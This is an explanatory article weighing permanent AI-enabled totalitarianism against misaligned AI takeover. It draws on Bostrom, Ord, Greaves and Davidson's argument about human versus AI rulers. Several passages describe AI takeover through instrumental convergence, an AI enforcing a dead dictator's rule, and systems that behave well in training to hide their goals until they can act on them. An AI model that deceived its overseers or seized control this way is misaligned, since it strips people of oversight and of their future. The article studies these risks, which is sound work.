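# Permanent AI-enabled totalitarianism and misaligned AI takeover: which is the worse catastrophe

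## The two catastrophes and the terms of the comparison

Permanent AI-enabled totalitarianism and misaligned AI takeover are two ways advanced artificial intelligence might permanently ruin humanity's future. In the first, a person, party or state uses AI to control a whole population and never loses that control. In the second, AI systems with goals nobody intended gain lasting control of the world. Both belong to the study of existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, and people who study it disagree about which would be worse and which deserves more effort. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether any regime could last forever, and partly about values, such as how to compare a world with no people to a world full of people who cannot get free.

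### Totalitarianism

Dictatorship is a broader term than totalitarianism. Behrends (2017), in *Dictatorship*, uses it for many kinds of rule by force, from authoritarian to total, that lack free elections and checks on power. An ordinary dictator wants political obedience and may leave the rest of life more or less alone, whereas a totalitarian regime demands the subservience of the whole population to the state and maintains it through ideology, surveillance and violence. The word "totalitarian" comes from Fascist Italy, where Mussolini used it with pride, and political scientists adopted it in the 1950s to describe communist as well as fascist states, as Brooker recounts in *Non-Democratic Regimes*. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), identified totalitarianism by six features that support one another: an all-embracing ideology, a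 single party usually led by one man, a police force that rules by terror, a monopoly of mass communication, a monopoly of weapons, and a centrally directed economy. They noted that four of the six have a technological side. Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), used a stricter definition. She distinguished totalitarian rule by its aim, "the permanent domination of each single individual in each and every sphere of life", and thought that only Hitler's regime from 1938 and Stalin's from 1929, with its post-war extensions in Eastern Europe, had qualified. She described the camps as laboratories where guards used terror to strip people of all spontaneity.

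Real regimes fell short of that aim. Brooker cites a study of a German town under the Nazis in which local leaders could make people attend meetings and feign enthusiasm, though both sides largely understood this as a charade. Friedrich and Brzezinski expected terror to recede with time, as fear became habit and schools produced generations of believers. A regime that lasted a thousand years might therefore look much calmer than Moscow in 1937 and still be totalitarian.

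80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that stays in power for centuries, millennia or forever. So far, war, revolt and changes of leadership or belief have kept any totalitarian regime from lasting unchanged for much more than a century. The concern is that AI could remove those causes of collapse.

### Existential catastrophe, dystopia and lock-in

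Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as a threat that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept both halves of this definition, early extinction and a lasting, drastic loss of potential, but specified that the potential in question is for "desirable future development". Under both definitions, an existential catastrophe could happen without anyone dying, provided that the loss of potential was both drastic and permanent. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

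Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four kinds, and both catastrophes compared here appear in more than one. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, Bostrom's term for a condition far beyond the present one in technology and human capacities. In a "shriek", humanity or something descended from it reaches posthumanity but realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a slow, irrevocable erosion of everything worth having. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. The shrieks also include a "repressive totalitarian global regime", a stable and intolerant world government, perhaps based on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that chooses to bring about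 very little of the good it could. In a related crunch scenario, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and stops technological progress. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

By 2013 Bostrom had renamed the classes. Totalitarian rule could produce "permanent stagnation" if the regime froze technology before it matured, or "flawed realization" if it let technology mature and then used it badly. In a note he suggested that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. He observed that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction, and he judged the other classes to be "of comparable seriousness" because they too would ruin the prospects of every later generation.

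In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divides such catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. He further divides the dystopias by who wants them.

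- An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but nobody can leave, because people cannot coordinate to change it. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, and it endures.
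- An enforced dystopia is one that a small group wants and imposes on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard picture, and North Korea is arguably a local example.
- A desired dystopia is one that its inhabitants want, mistakenly. Ord's examples include a world that has locked in a single fundamentalist religion.

Totalitarianism usually begins as the enforced kind. But if Friedrich and Brzezinski were right about indoctrination, the grandchildren of the conquered might sincerely want the regime. If everyone informs on everyone else and people no longer know who believes in the regime, the result comes close to Alexander's example, because the system hardly needs a tyrant. So the three labels can describe successive stages of one regime, and a test based only on whether people consent would miss some of the worst cases.

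Ord deliberately leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. In a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, he requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", and he allows for some remote chance of recovery. Convergence Analysis would rather write "the vast majority" of that potential into the definition. On either wording, a totalitarian regime that ruled the world for five hundred years and then fell, leaving free people to carry on, would not be an existential catastrophe unless it did irreversible damage.

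The last term is lock-in, which in this literature means the point after which an important feature of the future is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, has collected several definitions. The philosopher William MacAskill describes it as an ideology or value system taking control of some or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote a long report on AI and lock-in, calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. His definition covers both good and bad features, and it doesn't require change to be impossible. Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so if a regime passes that point in 2060, the catastrophe happens then, though the regime's most miserable century may come much later.

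### Misalignment and AI takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. It may be extremely competent, and it need not hate anyone or feel anything. In Bostrom's example from 2002, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Its builders had mistakenly made solving the problem its final goal, when it was meant to be a means of helping someone. Bostrom pictured programmers writing goals in by hand, but developers now mostly train their systems on data and feedback, so a system may develop a goal that nobody wrote down and nobody can simply look up.

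A mistaken goal becomes dangerous on a large scale because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, a pattern Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. A capable enough system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to take control, whatever the goal was. The result is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes.

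The term covers a wide range of outcomes. The introductory text *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* says that an AI might wipe out humanity, perhaps only as a side effect, or lock humans into a perpetual dystopia. In a milder outcome, people might live comfortably on a small share of the Earth's resources but have no say in anything that matters. The loss of control might also be slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a failure in which there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, and Convergence Analysis thinks that this too would be an existential catastrophe.

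Human extinction does not settle how bad a takeover is on Bostrom's terms, either. He defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, which would seem to include an AI built on Earth. Read strictly, this means that a takeover that kills every human and leaves a thriving machine civilisation is a catastrophe only if that civilisation contains little of value. His example is a rich and highly capable future in which machines have replaced people and none of the machines is conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it. Many people will judge the murder of everyone alive to be a catastrophe whatever follows, which fits poorly with Bostrom's definition.

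In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over the world, and the AI does what they want. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a few people in control of the first superintelligence could select its goals and form a world government. Formation Research similarly distinguishes "AI-enabled" lock-in, which humans lead with the help of AI, from "AI-led" lock-in. Human takeover need not produce totalitarianism, since a usurper might rule mildly, and an existing government could become totalitarian without any usurper. 80,000 Hours describes a borderline case in which an AI goes on running a dictator's army and police long after his death, in pursuit of the goals he gave it. No human rules in that world, but the case belongs with totalitarianism because the AI is doing what the dictator intended.

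### Probability and the loss ratio

Any comparison depends on how probable each catastrophe is and how much would be lost if it happened. One catastrophe can be worse but less probable. 80,000 Hours, for example, calls life under a stable totalitarian regime a fate as bad as extinction or even worse, but ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because the path to such a regime involves several unlikely steps.

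The second quantity can be put as a ratio. Let V be the value of the future that humanity would have if it avoided both catastrophes, T the value of a future under permanent totalitarianism, and A the value of a future after an AI takeover. The loss ratio is

r = (V − T) / (V − A)

The two catastrophes are equally bad when r = 1, and totalitarianism is worse when r is above 1. If the takeover means extinction and an empty world counts as zero, then r = 1 − T/V. A regime under which the future kept a tenth of its value would give r = 0.9. If life under the regime were worse than no life at all, T would be negative, and T = −V/2 would give r = 1.5. Since each catastrophe covers many possible outcomes, T and A are best read as averages over those outcomes, weighted by probability.

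This explains why people who count future lives heavily tend to put r near 1. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what is at stake assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which comes to about 10^16 lives of normal length. A regime that ruled ten billion people for a thousand years would ruin about 10^11 lives, a hundred-thousandth as many. Measured this way, nearly all of the loss in either catastrophe is the good future that never comes, and the regime's direct victims add very little to it. r can be far above 1 only if the misery itself lasts for something like the lifetime of the species, or spreads with it into space. Bostrom mentioned in a note that some states of being may be far worse than death, and that his scale of severity could be extended to "hellish", but he did not pursue the idea.

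Other views of value give other answers. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will ask whether they would rather die or live under the regime, and people differ on that. On suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering, a world without consciousness may be no catastrophe at all. V − A then shrinks towards zero or turns negative, and r grows without limit or becomes meaningless. The comparison also depends on what counts as lost. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes. Consider a regime with a one-in-ten chance of falling early enough for everything to be recovered. If the other outcomes are worth at least zero, the expected value T is at least a tenth of V, and r against extinction is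 at most 0.9. Measured by potential, the loss depends on whether a one-in-ten chance of recovery means that the potential still exists.

Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss, so permanent totalitarianism has the larger expected loss only if r is greater than the probability of AI takeover divided by the probability of permanent totalitarianism. If those probabilities were, for illustration, 10% and 1%, r would have to exceed 10. If the takeover means extinction, T would then have to be below minus nine times V, meaning that the tyranny would be more than nine times as bad as an entire flourishing future is good. Few people believe that, so with probabilities that far apart, the dispute about which outcome is worse would hardly affect the ranking. It would decide the ranking if the probabilities were close. Even then, the ranking would not settle where to put effort, which also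 depends on how much people's actions can change the probability, as Bostrom noted in 2002.

Some writers treat permanent totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe comparable to extinction, with r close to 1; the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry gives both as its examples. Others think a human dictator with powerful AI would be worse than a misaligned AI, which puts r above 1. A third group considers misaligned AI the greater danger, because a tyranny leaves people alive and might one day end, or because takeover is much more likely. The economist Bryan Caplan worried in a 2008 chapter that governments frightened of catastrophe may build the surveillance and global authority that a totalitarian movement could then capture. If he is right, nobody can weigh the two probabilities separately, since some measures that lower the chance of an AI takeover would raise the chance of a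 permanent tyranny.

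## The view that permanent totalitarian rule is itself an existential catastrophe

Extinction would end every future that humanity could have had. Several writers think an inescapable tyranny would do nearly the same damage, even though billions of people would go on living under it. The loss would be enormous because, as Ord points out in the introduction to his book, the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which would give millions of generations the chance to end disease, poverty and injustice for good. A regime that lasted that long would deny all of them that chance.

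Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, starts with the death tolls of past regimes. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and twentieth-century totalitarian regimes together killed tens of millions of people, perhaps over 100 million. Clare argues that a regime that never fell would also end any hope of improvement, so he calls it as bad as extinction or worse. An earlier version of the article classed such a regime as an enforced dystopia in Ord's sense, and so as an existential risk.

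William MacAskill worries more about locked-in values than about cruelty. In *What We Owe the Future*, as Clare recounts, he describes rulers who tried to avoid dying. Several Chinese emperors experimented with immortality elixirs, some of which probably contained lead, and Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Rulers have long wanted to rule for ever, but so far they have lacked the means. In *The grim fate that could be 'worse than extinction'*, Minardi (2020) asked how permanent Nazi rule might have become if Germany had built the atomic bomb before the United States.

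The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A totalitarian regime comes to rule all or most of humanity.
2. Nobody can overthrow or reform it, then or later.
3. Life under the regime holds far less value than the life humanity would otherwise have had.
4. An event that permanently removes most of the value of humanity's future destroys humanity's potential, and is therefore an existential catastrophe.
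5. So the arrival of such a regime is an existential catastrophe.

Someone can accept all of this and still think such a regime very improbable, as Clare does. The argument also doesn't depend on a death toll. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates recoverable disasters from three permanent endpoints (the collapse of civilisation, human disempowerment and extinction) and concludes that mortality alone cannot measure a catastrophe's severity.

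### How much of humanity the regime must rule

Clare requires only that the regime dominate all of the world or "at least a substantial part" of it. A regime could meet this condition by ruling a third of humanity forever, within fixed borders, while everyone else lived freely. Communist governments ruled about 33% of the world's people in the mid-1980s, and the Mongols once ruled about 30%. Clare thinks the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be for a totalitarian movement to capture one great power and entrench itself there, since it would not have to conquer anyone.

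If the lives of the regime's subjects are worth nothing, and everyone else does as well as they would have done anyway, the world loses a third of its future value. How large a loss must be to count as existential is a matter of convention. Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% of the expected value of the future would be a reasonable threshold, and a third falls short of both. For the loss to reach 50%, the subjects' lives would have to be worse than nothing, and about half as bad as free lives are good. For it to reach 90%, they would have to be 1.7 times as bad as free lives are good.

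This arithmetic assumes that the regime's share of the future will match its share of the present population, but it might not. If the free countries settled space and the regime stayed on Earth, its share would shrink towards zero. If the regime settled space first, or could veto how anyone else used it, its share could grow from a third of humanity in 2050 to most of humanity later. So the share of people it rules when it becomes permanent is a poor guide to how much it destroys.

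Some critics would reject measuring the loss as a share at all. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that people who commit genocide want to permanently remake the human condition by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, and that this already fits Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. This seems to stretch the definition, since Bostrom requires a drastic loss to the potential of all Earth-originating intelligent life. But the objection still matters, because a percentage hides the fact that when a regime wipes out a people, their loss is total and as permanent as extinction.

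A more practical objection, made in the essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, is that rules of thumb have become vocabulary that steers people away from working out expected values. For example, on the figures above, a 3% chance of the regional regime, which would lose a third of the future, is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. Anyone who considers only "existential" events would give that regime no weight.

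### Permanence, escape and the regime that falls

The premise that nobody can ever overthrow the regime is too strong if taken literally. Greaves shows why with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian government takes over the world, and its technology makes it highly likely to last until humans die out, but there is around a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has barely reduced it, because humanity could still reach that future if the regime fell. On that reading almost nothing would count as an existential catastrophe, since even an extinct humanity could in principle reappear through a quantum fluctuation.

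Greaves concludes that humanity's potential has to mean its expected value. If life under the regime is worth nothing and the chance of a full recovery is 1%, the takeover has removed 99% of the value and easily qualifies as an existential catastrophe. She also rejects an alternative that Ord considered, which defines potential as the value to expect if humanity follows the best possible course of action. That definition would exclude permanent dictatorship, because a dictator who followed the best possible course would resign. Yet permanent dictatorship is a disaster because the people in charge do not act well.

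*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It reserves its most severe category, "strict" loss of control, for harms from which society could never recover, whatever it did. Extinction meets that standard, but a regime with even a 1% chance of falling does not, and it is hard to imagine a real government with no chance of falling. The argument about tyranny should therefore assume only that the regime is very unlikely ever to fall.

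A cruel world regime that lasted 500 years and then collapsed would leave almost all of humanity's future intact, however horrible it was for the twenty or so generations who lived under it. If humanity has a billion years on Earth, as Bostrom cautiously assumes, the regime would take up one two-millionth of that time.

The damage the regime leaves behind could matter much more. Suppose it destroys so many cultures, records and habits of free government that every later century is 10% worse than it would have been. That loss is about two hundred thousand times larger than the loss of the 500 years themselves. It would still fall below Greaves's thresholds, but it suggests that the length of a temporary tyranny should not be the main concern.

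On a definition based on expected value, whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe also depends on the evidence available when the regime took power. If that evidence supported a 99% chance of permanence, the takeover was an existential catastrophe at the time. The collapse 500 years later was then what Greaves, following Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as a catastrophe lowers it. On a definition based only on the actual outcome, no existential catastrophe took place. The expected-value definition is more useful to people deciding how hard to resist, because they cannot know the outcome in advance.

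In another of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", a resistance movement goes on hoping for generations while only the regime's inner core knows that its AI has made the regime permanent. It would be odd to say that the catastrophe happens on the day the public finds out. Greaves avoids this result by considering only what an event would bring about, not what it would reveal. Learning of the lock-in doesn't make the future any worse, so the takeover remains the catastrophe.

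A short tyranny could still be an existential catastrophe if it contained enough suffering. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates more tortured people this century than are expected to live after 2200, before everything returns to normal. Measured by expected value, this is as bad as extinction. She calls the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition could exclude it by requiring permanence. It would look more realistic if AI systems turned out to deserve moral consideration. Clare raises the possibility of a "digital totalitarianism", in which a state denies such systems any protection and uses them in ways that make them suffer. There is no obvious limit to how many of them a state could run.

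### How bad the tyranny is on different theories of value

Greaves counts any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. Applying this definition to a tyranny means comparing a bad life with no life, which theories of value do in very different ways.

On the total view, the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. A tyranny is therefore worse than extinction only if the average life under it is worse than not existing. This is hard to judge from outside. Even under terrible regimes, most people have families and friends as well as fear, but the average also includes everyone in the camps.

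More strangely, the total view can rank a harsh regime far above a comfortable one if the harsh regime rules many more people. Suppose that free people would have settled space, become a thousand times as numerous, and had an average lifetime welfare of 10, where 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A regime that keeps everyone on Earth in considerable comfort, with an average welfare of 9, preserves less than a thousandth of that value, so its loss ratio r against extinction is above 0.999. A harsh regime that settled space and ruled as many people as the free future would have had, with lives barely worth living and an average welfare of 1, would be over a hundred times better than the comfortable one. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the total view.

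Someone who counts only people now alive gets the opposite result. Extinction takes away all the value of their remaining years, while tyranny takes away only some of it. If it takes half, r is 0.5. Permanence also stops mattering, because everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, so a regime that lasts 120 years is as bad as one that lasts forever. The view is hard to extend to future people, because a world regime would change who meets whom and therefore who is born. After a few generations, none of its subjects would have existed in a free world. On a strict version of the view, the regime has not made any of them worse off, unless their lives are worse than never existing.

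A common variation holds that creating miserable people is bad, but failing to create happy people is not. On this view, extinction does no harm to the unborn, while a cruel regime does more harm with every generation, so r can become very large, as it does on suffering-focused ethics. This may explain Greaves's observation that people who doubt that premature extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. However, they cannot use extinction as the benchmark for how bad the takeover would be.

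80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that on some philosophical views, justice and political power have value in themselves, apart from welfare. Whether this makes tyranny worse than extinction depends on how one thinks of freedom. If freedom is a good that makes lives better, an empty world and an enslaved world both lack it, but the enslaved world still has other goods. If subjection is an evil in itself, the enslaved world contains billions of instances of an evil that is absent from the empty one.

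The loss of moral progress is another reason for concern, even for people unsure what is valuable. The same article gives the example of the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. A ruler who never questions his own outlook would make his mistakes irreversible, including those nobody has yet recognised. Someone who thinks the value of the future depends mostly on people continuing to learn what is good should put r near 1 for any regime that stops this, however comfortable its subjects. The article concedes that a ruler who wanted to find out what was right might encourage more moral reflection than a free society would. But this reflection would draw on a narrow range of experience and last only as long as he wanted it to.

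All these views give clearer answers about cruel regimes than about a permanent dictatorship that is rich and mild. 80,000 Hours lists some reasons why one might arise. AI could produce so much wealth that most people live better than today's richest, and a ruler certain of staying in power would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents, since governments mostly do these things to protect themselves. The organisation does not find these reasons particularly compelling, partly because spite and fanaticism would remain, but thinks them plausible enough to weigh.

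If such a ruler left private life alone, the regime would not be totalitarian in the ordinary sense. Suppose it also let humanity spread and prosper, with an average welfare of 9 where free people would have had 10. On the total view r is 0.1, a serious loss but far from an existential one. A stricter utilitarian could still call it a dystopia. The EA Forum gives the example of a world in which everyone permanently enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, which might contain only a small fraction of the happiness possible in a future designed for positive experience. People who give great weight to self-government will also call the mild regime a catastrophe, because nearly everyone has lost any say over the future and any way of getting it back. Most others would call it existential only if they expected the ruler to waste most of humanity's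 potential. They should also consider that he could become harsher and still hold power.

80,000 Hours has moved towards treating concentrated power as the problem, even if the ruler is benevolent. In 2024 it listed stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", its label for problems that may be extremely pressing but are poorly understood. By 2026 it rated extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and ranked AI takeover first. The newer category includes benevolent dictators and small ruling groups as well as tyrants, so the higher rating does not show that the organisation now thinks permanent totalitarianism is more likely.

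### Whose values decide

The most basic objection is to the fourth premise, which counts a loss of value as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that defining existential catastrophe this way ties the study of risk to one group's values. They think this group holds a "techno-utopian" outlook, which combines total utilitarianism, a belief in the value of becoming posthuman, and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future can outweigh everything else. Few people share it. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. They also point out that Bostrom's original definition would count a billion years of sustainable, equitable human life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction.

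Ord tries to avoid choosing among values by proposing that humanity first reach safety and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order is wrong, because nobody can tell which futures are dystopian without first deciding what is valuable. They also object that the usual definitions do not specify how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to be permanent. The regional regime and the regime that falls after 500 years support this objection, since whether each counts as an existential catastrophe depends on where the thresholds are set.

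The objection is serious when applied to social orders. Ord might call a devout society that wants no further change a "desired dystopia", while its members might see it as the fulfilment of history. Listing such a society beside an asteroid strike treats a disagreement about how to live as a physical hazard.

But the objection is much weaker against a cruel tyranny, largely for reasons Cremer and Kemp give themselves. They accept that almost nobody would want to live in certain futures, and they suggest that scholars begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. A permanent regime that rules by terror is a very strong candidate. Its subjects would reject it, at least until they had been indoctrinated, and so would utilitarians and defenders of freedom, though for different reasons.

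Ord and Cotton-Barratt have suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. One could replace "loss of value" with something like "a world government that keeps its population in subservience by force and is very unlikely ever to fall". People with different values could then agree on which regimes fit. But they would still disagree about how bad those regimes were, and Greaves is not convinced that a descriptive definition makes discussion any easier. A definition based on extinction has the same difficulty, because some people believe that human extinction would be good for other species and good on balance.

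Cremer and Kemp would have one group of researchers study how catastrophes happen and how probable they are, and would make the ethics of different kinds of society a separate field, open to public deliberation. This works well for judging whether a regime could last permanently, since historians and engineers can study that without agreeing on how bad the regime would be. It works less well for setting priorities, because a government dividing its effort between preventing a permanent tyranny and preventing an AI takeover needs some view of how bad each would be, even if it never states that view. Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to let many more people take part in forming it.

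## The view that a human dictator would be worse than a misaligned AI

A permanent tyranny and an AI takeover would each put the whole future under one ruler or ruling group, so the comparison depends partly on which ruler would be worse. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who co-wrote a report on AI-enabled coups, thinks it might be the human. He made his case in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), published in January and revised in May. He calls it a rough research note and says only that he is "leaning towards" this answer.

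Davidson writes about human takeover in general, and permanent totalitarianism is one of its harsher outcomes. If the average human takeover is worse than the average AI takeover, then a permanent totalitarian regime is worse by a wider margin, and r is above 1. Even if Davidson is wrong about the average human takeover, a totalitarian one might still be worse than an AI takeover.

### Evolution and training

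Davidson starts with ordinary people and ordinary AI systems. Evolution favored selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and often favored cruelty. Growing up in a society corrects some of this, but other people cannot read our thoughts or watch us all the time, so we still benefit from subtler kinds of selfishness.

Developers first train an AI model to predict a huge quantity of text, much of it written by selfish or malevolent people. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely, usually with the aim of making the model helpful, honest and harmless. Davidson points out that developers can monitor a model constantly, perhaps even its reasoning, and can try to reward only good behaviour, which evolution never did. They will sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake,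 but he thinks no human has ever received so much reward for kindness. He finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than people, but notes that a system that cares about human welfare might still seek power to promote it.

Some experiments fit this picture, though they tested models that are now old. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with about 37% for human players. In the "dictator game", in which one player decides how to share a sum with another, it also divided the money more fairly than people did.

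Other experiments were less favorable to AI systems. When successive generations of AI agents played a game of giving, in which each agent could see how others had recently behaved, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents came to cooperate while GPT-4o agents came to betray one another. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4 never cooperated again once the other player had betrayed it. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* guessed from such experiments that Claude is probably more altruistic than the median Westerner and that most other models are about as altruistic or a bit less so. The commenter added that the models had nothing at stake, because they could neither earn nor spend money. "AI systems" may therefore be too broad a category for the argument, since much depends on which company's system takes over.

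A more serious objection is that good behaviour in training may reveal nothing about a system's goals. Another contributor to the LessWrong thread argued that a capable enough system would behave perfectly whatever its goals, because behaving well would get it through training and into a position to act on them. Training rewards the behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a kind system from one that is waiting for its chance. If this is right, the decency of today's models is weak evidence about the character of a system able to take over the world, and Davidson's argument loses its starting premise.

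His defenders in the thread asked for evidence that Claude would stop being nice if someone fooled it into believing it already ruled the world. One argued that anyone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that role. The reply was that ruling the world is so unlike anything in training that good behavior there may not carry over. Researchers could try this test on current models, but a system clever enough to take over might also be clever enough to recognize the test.

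### Selecting for those who seize power

Even if the average AI is nicer than the average person, Davidson stresses that what matters is the character of the people and AI systems that would actually seize power. He suspects that this makes the AI look worse. We know roughly how human values vary but far less about what future AI systems will value, so the range of possibilities for AI is wider and the worst possibilities are worse.

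An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose the values of humans and AIs are scored so that higher is better. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, while AI scores follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The wider spread mostly represents our ignorance about AI values. Suppose also that only humans and AIs scoring below −1 would seize power given the chance, and that all of them would.

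The cut-off lies one standard deviation below the mean for both groups, so about 16% of each would seize power. In a bell curve, members below that point average about 1.525 standard deviations below the mean. The humans who seize power therefore average 0 − 1.525, or about −1.5, and the AIs that do average 1 − (2 × 1.525), or about −2.05. The AIs that seize power are worse on average than the humans who do, even though AIs as a whole are better on average.

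This result depends heavily on the AI standard deviation. If it were 1, like the human one, only about 2% of AI systems would seize power, and they would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans who seize power. The two kinds of ruler would be equally bad if it were about 1.24. Nobody can measure the real figure, so the selection effect alone cannot settle the comparison.

### Disobedience and bad values

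Davidson draws a graph of this kind but says its cut-off is in the wrong place. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want the future to be like. A saint who cared only about results might take over the world to end poverty. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* supports part of this. It holds that the usual argument for expecting an AI to seek power applies only if the AI cares about causing outcomes in the world. Those outcomes could be good or bad.

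An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, meaning willing to accept human control and correction. They might still have given it fairly good values. Some researchers, particularly those influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think corrigibility is unnatural for a goal-directed system. If so, developers could fail to achieve it for reasons that do not apply to teaching good values. Davidson admits that if one failed, the other probably went less well too, but he treats a takeover as strong evidence of disobedience and only moderate evidence of bad values.

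Suppose each person and each AI in the invented example also has an obedience score, and the least obedient 16% of each group seize power. How bad their values are depends on the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 1 means that the least obedient always have the worst values, and 0 means that obedience is unrelated to values. The average value score of those who seize power is their group's mean minus 1.525 × correlation × standard deviation.

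| Correlation between obedience and values | Average human seizer | Average AI seizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.53 | −2.05 |
| 0.66 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the correlation is below about 0.66, the AI is the better ruler. The correlation may also differ between humans and AIs. Davidson thinks that a person who seizes the world is likely to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (being manipulative and unscrupulous), which implies a high correlation for humans. With correlations of 0.75 for humans and 0.25 for AIs, a human who seizes power scores −1.14 and an AI that does so scores 0.24.

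Even so, he thinks a takeover would be evidence that should make people more worried about AI. He still prefers the AI because he expected AI values to be much better to begin with and thinks the selection of humans could be very harsh.

Davidson also doubts that an AI would want anything alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn, so an AI's goals would at least be recognisable to us, and developers will be trying hard to make them good. A contributor to the thread replied that neural networks trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. For example, a network meant to identify tumours might learn to identify the rulers in the pictures. That goal is easy to describe in human terms, but the contributor expected the mistakes of more complex systems to be harder to describe, though he admitted this was only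 intuition. Another contributor noted that when researchers replace a component inside a network with a module that follows a plain-language explanation of what the component did, the replacement often fails. This suggests that the concepts inside these systems may match ours less neatly than Davidson hopes.

### Automated training and the difficulty of alignment

Davidson is himself unsure whether the kindness will last. Internet text is running out, so he expects developers to train future systems largely on tasks in automated environments, such as games, software engineering and AI research, with a program scoring the results. Such training rewards whatever makes a system productive, and it might produce a strong desire to solve hard problems or an aversion to doing anything a task doesn't strictly require. An AI that ruled the world with such drives could spend the future on something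 almost worthless to people. Davidson expects developers to still give the system some training in kindness, so he thinks it would create a good deal of value while wasting large parts of the future.

How much kindness training a system gets may depend on its job. He expects counselling and teaching systems to get a lot, and engineering or logistics systems to get little. This is a problem for his conclusion, because a system that does AI research or runs infrastructure seems better placed to seize power than one that counsels people. As a remedy, he suggests that developers could train a software-engineering system inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and occasionally assess its conduct for honesty and helpfulness as well as results.

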